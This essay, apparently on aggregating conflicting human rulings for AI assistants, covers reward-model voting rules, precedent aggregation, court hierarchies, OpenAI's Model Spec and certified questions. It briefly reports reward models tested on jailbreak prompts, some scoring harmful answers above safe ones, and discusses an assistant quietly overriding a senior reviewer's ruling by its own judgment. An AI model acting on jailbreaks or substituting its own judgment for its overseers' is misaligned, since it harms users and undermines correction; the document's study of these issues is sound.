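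The weights don't have to be exact. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) proves that Condorcet's conclusion is very unlikely to hold for an arbitrary set of independent voters, but almost certain to hold once their weights correlate well enough with competence. Shared errors are harder to fix by weighting. Kohli tried weighting the models by their accuracy and using a standard method that estimates each voter's error rates from the pattern of votes. These methods closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and independent voters, even when the weights came from the correct answers.

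### Training on pooled preferences

Developers also combine people's verdicts when they train models, often without choosing a rule for it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to give each response a score. The developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. The usual formula for the reward model, the Bradley–Terry model, puts the probability that a rater prefers response a to response b at

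e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)),

where u is the score. Each response has one score, and the formula has no place for who the rater was. It treats disagreement as noise around a common opinion, though much of the research that *Hidden Consensus* (2026) covers suggests otherwise.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters disagree, the reward model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another response from the same list. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model that can give each response any score.

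This happens because training adjusts the scores until the number of comparisons each response should win, according to the formula, matches the number it did win. A higher score always means more expected wins, so a response with more wins must end up with a higher score. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace this equality to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and explain that Borda count favors responses that most people find acceptable over responses that some love and others hate. Critics reply that this rewards blandness.

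An average can also produce an action that no reviewer would approve. Suppose A and D want the assistant to tell the doctor today, and B wants it to wait for the patient's appointment in 15 days. The average is to tell the doctor in five days, which A and D consider too late and B considers a breach of confidence.

Borda count can do this less obviously. Suppose the same reviewers rank five acts: passing on the message, saying nothing, and three wordings of a vague note that asks the doctor to call the patient without saying why. A and D put passing on the message first, then the three notes, then silence. B puts silence first, then the notes, then passing on the message. All three rank the notes in the same order. With four points for first place down to zero for last, the first note wins with 9 points, against 8 for passing on the message. Yet none of the reviewers would approve any of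 the notes, because A and D think the doctor might not call for a week, and B thinks that even a vague note betrays the patient.

| Act | Preferred to telling by | Preferred to silence by | Borda count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tell the doctor | – | A, D | 0.67 |
| Say nothing | B | – | 0.33 |
| Note, first wording | B | A, D | 0.75 |
| Note, second wording | B | A, D | 0.50 |
| Note, third wording | B | A, D | 0.25 |

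The first note wins a third of its comparisons with telling, two thirds of those with silence, and all of those with the other notes. Its average win rate is 0.75, so a reward model would score it highest. With only one note on the list, telling would have won, with an average of 0.67 to the note's 0.50.

The result therefore depends on how many versions of the note the chatbot wrote. Halpern and colleagues consider this a real risk for language models, which produce many paraphrases of the same answer. They describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses that are very similar to others, but someone must first define similarity.

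Developers often take a majority vote on each pair before training the reward model. In the same idealized setting, this replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majorities they win. Telling beats each of the other four acts by two to one, so it would rank first under Copeland.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters who understand Borda count can also gain by lying. If D pretends to like the notes in reverse order, the first note drops to 0.58 and telling wins. But lying can backfire. If A and D both pretend to prefer silence to any note, silence gets 0.83 and wins, though it is the option both of them want least.

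Counting preferences also ignores how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US government aid for low-income students. If this information gives 10 points to each of the 20 percent who need it and takes 1 point from everyone else, the average gain is 1.2 points, but four users in five vote against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. They proved that no method that learns only from comparisons like these can always recover the average benefit. They also warn that giving the most weight to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

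Siththaranjan and colleagues then tested the effect of pooling on an Anthropic data set in which raters had compared some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They trained three reward models and tested them on "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4 percent of the prompts. The model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons did so for 3.7 percent, but it was no better than chance at recognizing helpful answers. The model trained on both sets scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1 percent of the prompts.

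Their alternative is a reward model that gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single one. The range tends to be wide where the two standards disagree. On the combined data, one version did slightly worse than the ordinary model when they used its average scores (32.1 percent), but scoring each response by the bottom of its range cut the rate to 13.4 percent. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2 percent, against 68.2 percent for the ordinary model. This method still combines verdicts, but it favors responses that don't score badly under either standard.

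Actual reward models can't score each response independently, because the same parameters produce every score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that, as a result, a trained model can rank one response above another even when every rater prefers the second. This can happen because training optimizes the overall fit to the data, and a unanimous comparison may have little effect on that fit if its two responses differ in ways that matter little for the other comparisons.

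Hollender (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, applies the same mathematics to written principles, treating each as a voter. A response can get a higher reward than one that is more helpful and less toxic. Hollender shows that choosing the training comparisons evenly enough prevents this in an idealized setting. This is encouraging because developers can control their training data more easily than their raters' opinions.

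### Voting among precedents

An assistant with a case base can vote more openly, because it can list the applicable rulings and count them. The philosopher Ilaria Canavotto proposed choosing the decision that conflicts with the fewest precedents. Morello and Ciabattoni show that this is the same as a majority vote, because deciding for one side conflicts with exactly the precedents that favor the other. In the clinic case, telling the doctor conflicts with Ruling 2, while staying silent conflicts with Rulings 1 and 3. The assistant therefore tells the doctor, by a vote of two to one.

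Majority voting also keeps the assistant consistent. Suppose one message is a stronger case for telling than another. Every ruling for telling that applies to the weaker case also applies to the stronger one, and every ruling for silence that applies to the stronger case also applies to the weaker one. So the margin in favor of telling is at least as large in the stronger case. As long as the case base stays the same, the assistant will never tell in one case and keep quiet in a stronger one, even though its precedents contradict each other.

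In *The Result Model under Inconsistent Knowledge*, Morello, Ciabattoni and Gray tested majority voting and its alternatives on 201 of the US drug-stop decisions described earlier. Annotators had coded each case for 18 factors, such as nervous behavior or refusing consent to a search, all of which favor the government. The courts found enough suspicion to prolong the stop in about 62 percent of the cases. The researchers split the cases at random 30 times, each time using 80 percent as precedents to predict the courts' decisions in the other 20 percent.

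They compared five methods:

- Strict voting gives a verdict only if every applicable precedent favors the same side, and otherwise abstains.
- Majority voting counts the applicable precedents and abstains on a tie.
- The Bayesian vote also counts precedents, but each one's chance of casting its vote depends on its reliability.
- LOPA, the Log-Odds Precedent Aggregator, adds up evidence weighted by reliability.
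- A random forest, a standard machine-learning method, learns patterns in the factors without using precedents at all.

Coverage is the percentage of test cases in which a method gives a verdict. Macro-F1 measures accuracy, with 1 as a perfect score. For each side, it combines how often the method is right when it picks that side with the share of that side's wins it finds. It then averages the two sides' scores equally so that the government's more frequent wins don't dominate. The last column shows macro-F1 after the researchers counted every abstention as a verdict for the government.

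| Method | Coverage | Macro-F1, cases with a verdict | Macro-F1, all cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict voting | 68.7% | 0.841 | 0.733 |
| Majority voting | 82.9% | 0.786 | 0.751 |
| Bayesian vote | 85.9% | 0.780 | 0.750 |
| LOPA | 85.9% | 0.783 | 0.754 |
| Random forest | 100% | 0.740 | 0.740 |

Strict voting abstained in 31 percent of cases. The Bayesian vote and LOPA abstained in 14 percent, presumably because no precedent applied, since both can break ties. The 17-point difference suggests that precedents conflicted in about one case in six. Strict voting scored highest on the cases it decided, at 0.84, but those cases were easier, and it scored lowest once the undecided cases went to the government by default. The 0.84 would matter more if a person decided the cases that strict voting left open.

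In the last column, LOPA beat majority voting by only 0.003 and the random forest by less than 0.014. Each test set had about 40 cases, so a single case changes a method's plain accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points. The 30 splits also all reuse the same 201 cases. The experiment therefore gives a developer little reason to expect better predictions from LOPA than from majority voting. Morello and colleagues call LOPA's gain modest and think its main advantages lie in how it explains its decisions.

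### How LOPA weighs a precedent

LOPA estimates the reliability of a precedent from the other cases to which it applies. If the courts decided r of those cases the same way as the precedent and s the other way, the estimate is r / (r + s). A precedent that courts followed in 8 cases out of 10 has the same estimate as one that they followed in 80 out of 100, but the second estimate is more certain. LOPA represents this certainty with a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible reliabilities from 0 to 1 that gets narrower as the counts grow.

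The Bayesian vote uses similar curves but handles weak precedents badly. A precedent with a reliability of one half is no better than a coin toss, but on average it still adds half a vote to its side. Three of these add 1.5 votes on average, enough to outvote an opposing precedent with a reliability of 0.95.

LOPA uses log-odds instead. Write logit(θ) for log(θ / (1 − θ)), the same weight as for reviewers of known skill. A precedent with a reliability of one half then gets a weight of zero, and one with 0.95 gets 2.94. The total is

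V = (1 − K) · log(g / d) + (sum of logit(θ) for the government's precedents) − (sum of logit(θ) for the driver's precedents),

where g and d are the shares of past cases that the government and the driver won, and K is the number of precedents in the sum. Each reliability already reflects how often that side wins in general, so the first term removes the extra copies. The probability that the government wins is 1 / (1 + e^−V). LOPA computes it many times with reliabilities drawn from the Beta curves and averages the results.

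The formula assumes that the precedents are independent pieces of evidence, which is false when one precedent's factors include all of another's. LOPA therefore prunes the list first, keeping one precedent from each group with identical factors and dropping any precedent when a closer one for the same side also applies.

Morello and colleagues illustrate this with a case that the driver won. The officer had noted nervous behavior, refusal to consent to a search, suspicious answers and a further factor recorded only as "other". Two precedents for the government applied, one with the first three factors and one with just nervousness and suspicious answers. The one applicable precedent for the driver had all four. Majority voting gives the case to the government, two to one. LOPA drops the government's two-factor precedent because the three-factor one is closer to the new case. It then rates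 the driver's precedent as more reliable than the government's remaining one, and correctly predicts that the driver wins.

If the reliabilities are 0.7 for the government's remaining precedent and 0.8 for the driver's, their weights are 0.85 and 1.39. The correction for base rates is −0.49, so V is −1.03 and the driver has a 74 percent probability of winning. The driver's strong precedent outweighed the government's two weaker ones partly because pruning had already removed one of the two.

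Pruning also makes the decisions easier to explain, since LOPA relied on an average of 2.5 precedents per decision, compared with 6.1 for the Bayesian vote. When LOPA abstained on cases where it was unsure, its accuracy on the rest generally rose. Some of the cases it abstained on had precedents for only one side, and some of those it decided confidently had precedents for both. Whether the precedents conflict is therefore not always a reliable sign of how hard a case is.

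Morello and colleagues list several limits. Their data had no dates, so the methods couldn't account for changes in the law. Pruning reduces the dependence between precedents without removing it. The courts also decided many borderline cases for the government, which favors methods that lean that way, and the researchers expect LOPA to do better on data without this tilt. LOPA also lacks the consistency of a simple count, because adding a factor that favors the government can replace a reliable precedent with a closer but less reliable one, making the result less favorable to the government.

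The clinic shows a more serious problem. B's Ruling 2 applies to the cases behind Rulings 1 and 3, but A and D decided both the other way, so its reliability is zero out of two. Ruling 1 applies to the cases behind Rulings 2 and 3 and agrees with one of them, so its reliability is one half. Reliability here measures agreement with the other reviewers, so B looks unreliable only because A and D outnumber B. That measure is fine for predicting what courts will do. But if B is the only reviewer who understands how patients react to a breach of confidence, a weighted vote would give B's ruling less weight than a simple count would.

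### When majorities contradict themselves

Developers who want an assistant to generalize may ask reviewers for their reasons as well as their verdicts on what to do, and then the majority's reasons can contradict the majority's verdict. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives the example of three workers who own their company together and are deciding whether to give up a pay raise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should buy it if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can all bear the loss of pay.

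| Question | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | Majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the danger serious? | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Would the guard work? | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Is the loss bearable? | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Give up the raise? | no | no | no | no |

Each worker's views are logical. A majority accepts each of the three reasons for the purchase, but all three workers oppose it. If the group votes on the reasons and follows the result, it makes a purchase that none of its members wants. If it votes on the purchase, it rejects a conclusion that follows from reasons that each have majority support. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already found it in courts. Most of the judges may agree that there was a valid contract, and most may agree that the defendant's conduct would breach it, but only one judge holds both views and finds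 the defendant liable.

List and Pettit proved that majority voting is not the only method with this problem. Suppose at least two people judge at least two basic propositions, together with their conjunction ("both are true") and its denial. The group's judgments must be complete (it accepts each proposition or its negation), consistent, and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from what it accepts). No method can guarantee this while also meeting three conditions:

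- Universal domain: the method works for any combination of rational individual judgments.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference who holds which view.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on each proposition depends only on individual judgments about that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of these requirements. It can give up universal domain if its members' views are similar enough. For example, suppose the members can line up so that, on every question, everyone who answers yes is at one end. If the number of members is odd, the majority always agrees with the person in the middle, whose views are consistent. Giving up anonymity means letting a particular person decide, and giving up completeness means leaving some questions open.

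The remaining option is to give up systematicity by settling the reasons first and letting them determine the verdict. This suits an assistant that has to handle new cases, because the reasons can be applied to cases nobody has ruled on. But it can lead the assistant to do something that every reviewer of the case would call wrong, as in the workers' example. A developer who chooses this option should probably check the resulting verdicts with reviewers before the assistant acts on them.

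The dilemma can also build up over time. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to increase defense spending. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. Its earlier votes limit which decisions would be consistent, and there may be no majority for a consistent one. A case base grows in much the same way, with different reviewers ruling in different months, and each new majority ruling has to be consistent with the earlier ones.

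## Follow the ruling of the highest rank

Under List and Pettit's proof, a group can also keep its judgments consistent by giving up anonymity, so that it matters who holds which view. For a case base, that means ranking the reviewers and following the applicable ruling from the highest-ranked one. B is senior to A and D, so B's March ruling governs the new message at the clinic. The assistant stays silent, although two of the three applicable rulings favor telling the doctor.

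Rank gives one answer whenever a single reviewer outranks the others, whereas a vote can tie. An auditor can also check the answer from the records, because it depends only on who ruled and when. A simple count is just as easy to repeat, but a weighted vote depends on estimates of reliability that people can dispute. Adding junior rulings also cannot change the result. If ten more reviewers of A's rank ruled for telling, B's ruling would still govern.

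Following the highest rank also makes someone responsible for the ruling. If the patient comes to harm, B can explain or withdraw the ruling that kept the assistant quiet. Nobody could answer for the vague note that won the Borda count earlier, since no reviewer approved of it.

Finally, the assistant can follow rank without a theory of what is right, whereas Condorcet's theorem helps only if there is a correct verdict for the voters to find. B's ruling settles the matter whether B and A disagree because one of them made a mistake, because they have different values, or by chance. The drawback is that the assistant follows B just as firmly in all three cases.

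### The rule as an algorithm

Courts combine rank with time. In *When Precedents Clash*, Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024) turn this into an exact procedure based on the temporal-hierarchical principle, which says to follow the most recent decision of the highest court when precedents conflict. The procedure requires the facts of each case, the ranking of the courts, which courts bind which, and the order of the decisions. For common-law systems such as England's, they assume that higher courts bind lower ones (vertical stare decisis) and leave open whether a court is bound by its own decisions.

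Start with every earlier decision that applies to the new case under some test of relevance, such as the a fortiori test. Then:

1. Drop the decisions of courts that do not bind the court now deciding.
2. Drop the decisions that a court has since overruled.
3. Drop the deciding court's own decisions that it made per incuriam.
4. Of the rest, keep only those of the highest court.
5. Of those, keep only the latest, and decide the new case the same way.

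Steps 2 and 3 need definitions. A later decision overrules an earlier one if the earlier one applied to it as a precedent, the outcomes are opposite, and the later court had the power to overrule the earlier court. A court always has that power over the courts below it. It has power over its own past decisions only under special conditions. The UK Supreme Court, for example, sits in a larger panel than usual to depart from one of its precedents. (When the deciding court has this power in the new case, step 2 also removes all its own earlier decisions.)

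A decision is per incuriam if the court went against a precedent that bound it and that it had no power to overrule. But if that precedent was itself per incuriam, the court was free to ignore it. Checking this requires looking at the precedents behind that precedent, and so on back in time. The search always ends because the number of decisions is finite and each step leads to an earlier one. If the binding precedents conflicted, the court should have followed the latest from the highest court. If that court had issued conflicting precedents at the same time, any decision would have gone against one of them, so Di Florio and colleagues don't count it as per incuriam.

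A court may ignore its own per incuriam decisions but not those of a court above it. The English case *Cassell v Broome* affirmed that the Court of Appeal had to follow a House of Lords decision even if the Lords had made it per incuriam, and Canadian courts usually apply the same principle.

Di Florio and colleagues illustrate the procedure with five precedents from courts modeled on England's. Factors p, q and r favor the plaintiff, while t and v favor the defendant.

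| Decision, oldest first | Court | For the plaintiff | For the defendant | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Supreme Court | p | t, v | Plaintiff |
| 2 | Court of Appeal | p, r | t, v | Plaintiff |
| 3 | Supreme Court, free to overrule itself | p, r | t, v | Defendant |
| 4 | Court of Appeal | p | t, v | Plaintiff |
| 5 | Court of Appeal | p, q | t | Defendant |
| New case | High Court | p, q | t, v | ? |

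Decisions 1, 4 and 5 apply to the new case. Decision 2 doesn't, because the plaintiff there also had r. Decision 3 doesn't either, because it went to the defendant and the new plaintiff has q, which the plaintiff in Decision 3 lacked.

Step 1 removes no decisions, since the Supreme Court and the Court of Appeal both bind the High Court. Step 2 removes Decision 1, because the Supreme Court overruled it in Decision 3, where the plaintiff had a stronger case and still lost. That leaves Decisions 4 and 5, which conflict.

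Decision 4 was per incuriam. Decision 3 bound the Court of Appeal, and the plaintiff in Decision 4 had a weaker case than the one who lost in Decision 3, but won anyway. The High Court still may not ignore a mistake by the Court of Appeal, so step 3 leaves Decision 4 in place. Step 4 keeps both decisions because they come from the same court. Step 5 keeps Decision 5, the later one, and the defendant wins. (Decision 5 went against Decision 4, but it was not per incuriam, because the Court of Appeal may ignore its own mistakes.)

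In their 2025 paper, Di Florio and colleagues changed the definitions so that the two exceptions affect each other. A per incuriam decision can no longer overrule anything, so the precedent it seemed to overrule becomes binding again. A court is also not at fault for going against a precedent that another court had already validly overruled. The new example has six precedents. Two come from county courts, which bind nobody. The Supreme Court overruled a third, and a fourth was the High Court's own mistake. The remaining two come from the Supreme Court and a lower court, so the Supreme Court's decision prevails and the defendant wins again.

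In the clinic example, B acts as a higher court than A and D, and all three bind the assistant, which acts as the lowest court. All three rulings apply to the new message. Rulings 1 and 3 also applied to the March message, but B ruled the other way on it and so overruled both. Only Ruling 2 survives step 2, so the assistant stays silent. The assistant would also stay silent if B had ruled before A and D, because their rulings would then have been per incuriam, and step 4 would have removed them for their lower rank.

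If the assistant follows B and the list has only the clinic's four original factors, one ruling about one message would lead it to keep quiet about every patient in serious danger who asks it to.

### When the procedure gives one answer

Di Florio and colleagues prove that the procedure gives exactly one answer if at least one precedent survives the first three steps and no two of the surviving decisions from the highest court are simultaneous, because then only one of those decisions can be the latest. If no precedent survives, the procedure gives no answer.

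Two decisions count as simultaneous if they come so close together that the second court could not have taken the first decision into account, for example because its reasons had not been published. Di Florio and colleagues suggest this could mean the same day or week. If two simultaneous decisions by the highest court conflict, the procedure returns both outcomes, and the judge needs some other way to choose.

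Courts can meet this condition more easily than reviewers can. A supreme court gives a few dozen decisions a year and knows about all of them. Fifty senior reviewers might give thousands of rulings a week without reading one another's, and by the definition above, most rulings from the same week would be simultaneous. A developer could restore a unique answer by recording the time of each ruling to the second, but the answer would depend on which reviewer happened to submit first.

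The procedure can also give different answers to different courts. Suppose the clinic's reviewers have equal rank and each must follow the others' earlier rulings. B's March ruling conflicted with A's and D's earlier ones, so it was per incuriam. If the assistant counts as a fourth reviewer, step 3 lets it disregard B's ruling, and it tells the doctor. If it counts as a lower court, it may not disregard the ruling, and step 5 makes it follow B's ruling because it is the latest. Similarly, the same precedents could require a High Court judge to decide a case for one party and the Court of Appeal to decide it for the other.

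Most US circuits avoid this problem by following the earliest decision. Di Florio and colleagues list US courts among those that apply the temporal-hierarchical principle, but that description doesn't fit conflicts between panels of the same circuit.

### Broughton's stricter model

Gabriel Broughton included rank and time in a formal model of precedent in 2019. As Di Florio and colleagues describe the model, precedents from higher courts bind much more strictly than precedents from equal courts. Under it, a higher court's precedent applies whenever the reason behind it applies to the new case, even if other factors in that case favor the opposite outcome.

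Suppose B's reason in March was that the patient had asked for confidentiality. Another patient now asks for confidentiality but is in immediate danger, a factor that favors telling and was absent in March. Under the a fortiori test, Ruling 2 does not apply to this new case. In Broughton's model it still applies, so the assistant keeps quiet. Di Florio and colleagues leave the choice of test open, so their procedure works with either one.

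The two models differ more in how they treat mistakes. In Broughton's model, if the case base contains a decision that violated a higher court's precedent, the precedents no longer force any outcome in a new case. Di Florio and colleagues treat the offending decision as per incuriam and set it aside. Their approach seems much better for rulings on AI behavior. With many reviewers, someone junior will eventually overlook a senior ruling, and a single oversight shouldn't release the assistant from every precedent. Broughton also assumes that no two decisions are simultaneous and that equals always bind one another, which are demanding assumptions for reviewers who may never have met.

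### Rank in developers' own rules

AI companies already use rank to settle conflicts, though between instructions rather than rulings. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command for deciding which instructions apply when OpenAI, developers and users want different things. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version of the Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, on October 29, 2026. The update reorganized the document around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the chain of command is now in the section on that value. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

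The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and concluded that the hierarchy "remains fundamentally unchanged". In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) set out five levels of authority:

- Root rules come only from the Model Spec and are mostly prohibitions. Nobody can override them in a conversation.
- System rules also come from OpenAI, but they can vary with the product or with the user's age.
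- Developer instructions come from companies and individuals who build applications on the model.
- User instructions come from the people who talk to it.
- Guidelines are defaults that context can override. A user who asks for a realistic pirate, for instance, has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing.

The model should treat text it finds in web pages, files or quotations as information with no authority of its own. The rules for conflicts are similar to those Di Florio and colleagues formalized for courts.

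| Situation | Courts, as Di Florio and colleagues model them | Instructions, under OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different ranks | The highest court prevails | The higher level prevails |
| Same rank | The latest decision prevails | The latest message prevails |
| A mistake | A court may ignore its own, but not a superior's | The model sets aside an instruction that it suspects is mistaken |
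| A tie at the top | Both outcomes remain possible | If two root principles conflict, the model defaults to inaction |

OpenAI gives its models more discretion than English law gives a lower court, since a model may disregard a higher-ranked instruction that seems to be a mistake. This makes sense for instructions, because people often mistype or forget what they said earlier. It would be riskier for rulings, because an assistant that could dismiss B's ruling whenever it suspected a mistake would in effect have the top rank itself.

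Preferring the latest message also works better for instructions than for rulings. A user who gives two conflicting instructions has probably changed their mind, so the later one is better evidence of what they want. When D contradicts A, nobody has changed their mind, so the only reason to prefer D is its later date.

Defaulting to inaction is a sensible way to break a tie when doing nothing is safe. At the clinic, though, inaction means silence, which is one of the two disputed verdicts, so a clinic that adopted this default would side with B whenever its most senior reviewers disagreed.

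The chain of command doesn't rank the clinic's reviewers, either. If a ruling carried the authority of whoever commissioned it, OpenAI's reviewers would outrank the clinic's, and the clinic's would outrank the patient. That would settle conflicts between organizations, but A, B and D all work for the clinic, so their rulings would all have developer-level authority.

Developers rely on rank to different degrees. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. A model that works mainly from character presumably has to settle more conflicts by its own judgment and fewer by rank.

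### By what right does anyone rank the reviewers?

Someone has to decide that B outranks A, and whoever decides it controls every conflict between them. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* raised the same problem about the chain of command in the February 2025 version. OpenAI had moved all its other rules inside the chain, so whoever held the top level could change them. In later versions, root rules come only from the Model Spec, which OpenAI publishes, so outsiders can at least see most changes at the top. But OpenAI still writes the document and nobody outranks it, so it could move the rule on controlling the side effects of a model's actions from root to user level in the 2026 version. Users can now explicitly override that rule.

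One possible justification for B's rank is that B knows more. This is a claim about accuracy, so it can be tested, and we can use the weights from the jury theorem to calculate how accurate B must be. If A and D are each right 60 percent of the time and all three err independently, following B against both of them is the better choice only if B is right more than 69 percent of the time. Against ten such reviewers who all agree, B would have to be right more than 98 percent of the time. Under strict rank, B's ruling stands however many people disagree, so the rule approximates the best weighted vote well only when there are few juniors or the senior reviewer is far more accurate than they are.

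Knowledge also varies by subject. The privacy lawyer may know most about confidentiality and the doctor most about danger, so each ought to outrank the other on one part of the clinic's question. The procedure of Di Florio and colleagues can't yet represent this, because one court either binds another or doesn't, whatever the subject. They plan to let this depend on context, as it does for the English High Court, which by some accounts binds itself only when it hears appeals. Even then, the clinic would have to combine the two experts' answers, which brings back the discursive dilemma.

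Another reason to follow the highest rank is responsibility. If the clinic's medical director has to answer to regulators and families when something goes wrong, the director has a claim to decide, even if no wiser than the nurses. This reason suits disagreements about values, where there may be no correct answer. But it gives no say to the patients, who bear the worst consequences of either mistake.

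OpenAI's third reason for giving developers latitude is that it trusts competition to punish those who impose overly restrictive rules on their users. That may be right for writing tools, but a patient may never learn how the clinic's assistant handled what they told it in confidence, and one who does learn and objects may have no other clinic nearby.

None of these grounds justifies unlimited rank, but the case for rank gets stronger as its scope gets narrower. OpenAI says it imposes root rules only where it thinks they are necessary for the broad range of developers and users, and prefers to put as many instructions as possible at the lowest level, where users can easily override them. A clinic could likewise publish a short list of questions on which B has the final say, instead of giving B top rank on everything.

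### Outliers and stale rulings

A senior reviewer may hold views that hardly anyone shares. A vote would dilute those views, but this rule extends them to every case that the reviewer's rulings cover. The rule also ignores how closely a precedent matches the case. If both precedents apply, a senior ruling on an only loosely similar message overrides a junior ruling on a nearly identical one.

Defenders of rank can answer that the top position need not belong to one person. The highest courts decide by majority vote, and a clinic could likewise give top rank to a panel of three. The assistant can also follow B and still report that two other reviewers ruled the other way. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI wants something similar in its new Model Spec, with models flagging their disagreements with decisions while continuing to support human oversight. Mowshowitz also quotes OpenAI's warning that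 a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants is substituting its own judgment for theirs. An assistant that quietly ignored B as an outlier would be doing much the same.

I think reporting is a good answer only to the extent that somebody reads the reports. B is the one who can change the ruling and already knows that A and D disagree.

Old rulings are a similar problem. Di Florio and colleagues argue for following the latest decision because political, economic and social changes can affect a court's approach. That reason would also support following a lower court's recent decision over a higher court's old one, but the procedure never allows it. As in the US courts, someone at the top has to overturn the old ruling first, and a senior reviewer may have moved to another job.

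Changes in the facts are easier to handle than changes in attitude. Suppose that in May the clinic starts telling patients, before they write, that it will pass on any serious risk to the doctor. If somebody adds this announcement to the list of factors, it counts in favor of telling the doctor. The March case lacked it, so under the a fortiori test Ruling 2 no longer applies to patients who received the announcement, and B doesn't have to do anything. But suppose the staff come to think, over a few years, that confidentiality matters less than they once thought. No factor has changed, so the assistant will go on following B's old ruling.

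It would help if a senior ruling lost its rank after a set period, such as a year, unless B or B's successor renewed it. Once a ruling lapsed, the assistant would go by whatever other rulings applied. Renewals would take up senior reviewers' already scarce time, which is another reason to keep the number of top-ranked rulings small.

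## Put the question back to people

If the clinic makes B renew old rulings, a person looks at the question again on a fixed date. As soon as it finds a conflict, the assistant could also ask people at the clinic whether it should pass on the fourth patient's message.

One argument for asking is that nobody has ruled on a message like this one. A and D ruled on patients whose doctors had not asked to hear about such things, and B ruled on a patient who had not threatened to leave. Deciding by vote or by rank extends these rulings to a case with all four factors. The rulings conflict when extended this way, so they probably had not settled what to do in that case.

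The other argument is that the assistant lacks the standing to choose between rulings. It can use the a fortiori test to find that two rulings apply, but not to decide which one to drop. If it drops one by a method of its own choosing, it is making policy for the clinic, which is the job the clinic gave to A, B and D. A developer can remove this problem by telling the assistant in advance to count votes or follow rank, but then the developer has to choose a method before seeing how it handles the hard cases. Asking lets people look at the hard case first.

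### How one court asks another

American federal courts often have to apply state law, on which the state's highest court has the final say. If that court hasn't ruled on the point, a federal judge has to guess how it would rule. In 1960 the US Supreme Court reviewed a case in which a federal appeals court could not "make a competent guess" about how Florida's courts would read an insurance statute. The justices pointed out that Florida had passed a law letting federal courts put such questions to its supreme court. Other states followed, and by 2014 every state except North Carolina had a procedure for these certified questions, though Missouri's supreme court holds that it has no power to answer them.

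Many states use the same model law, under which a court that needs an answer from a state court must put its question in writing. The state court may answer if the point could decide the case and its own decisions contain no controlling precedent. Both conditions suit an AI system, which shouldn't ask if the answer wouldn't change what it does, or if a ruling already covers the point and no other ruling contradicts it.

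Federal appeals courts can also certify questions to the US Supreme Court, but this procedure is now rarely used. The Court accepted 72 such questions from 1927 to 1936, 20 in the next ten years, and only four since 1946. It expects the lower courts to use their own judgment, and it dislikes letting other courts force cases onto its docket.

The European Union relies on questions much more. National courts apply EU law, and the Court of Justice has final authority over what it means. A national court can ask it for an interpretation, called a preliminary ruling, and a court whose decisions nobody can appeal generally must. The Court of Justice answers the question of law but does not decide the dispute. Its answer binds every other national court that faces the same issue.

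In the CILFIT judgment of 1982, the Court of Justice allowed courts of last instance three exceptions:

- The question is irrelevant to the dispute.
- The Court of Justice has already interpreted the provision.
- The correct interpretation is so obvious that it leaves no room for reasonable doubt.

Courts that disagree can each find their own reading obvious, so the third exception needed more detail. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court clarifies its case-law in Cilfit* (2021), a press release on a later judgment, a national court must be convinced that the answer would be equally obvious to the other last-instance courts in the EU and to the Court of Justice. A provision does not create reasonable doubt merely because it allows several readings. But a court that learns of diverging lines of decisions must be "particularly vigilant" before it decides there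 is no doubt.

That was a slight relaxation. As Verfassungsblog (2021), a site on constitutional law, explains, the Court had held in an earlier case, *Ferreira da Silva*, that a national court had to ask when national decisions conflicted and courts in several countries found the provision hard to interpret. The Court's Advocate General, who advises it on cases, had wanted to relax the duty. Debrecen Sun's *The court should revisit its case law* (2021) quotes the reasons: requests were rising at a "staggering" rate, the Court's resources were limited, and a duty to ask about every reasonable doubt was unworkable.

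The Court has been stricter about explanations. The Dutch Council of State wanted to dismiss a Moroccan man's appeal over a residence permit with only summary reasons. Dutch law allows this so that judges can spend more time on important cases. *A national court or tribunal of last instance must always give reasons* (2026), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, reports the March judgment in the case. Even in a summary dismissal, the national court must explain specifically why one of the three exceptions applies, though it may adopt a lower court's explanation.

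The clinic's assistant could follow much the same rules. It need not ask when the patient has since agreed that the doctor may know, because the conflict no longer matters, or when the reviewers have already settled this conflict. It should treat the answer as obvious only if it has good reason to think that A, B and D would all find it obvious, and it can hardly have such a reason here. If it decides not to ask, it should record why, so that an auditor can find the cases where it should have asked.

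### When asking is worth the cost

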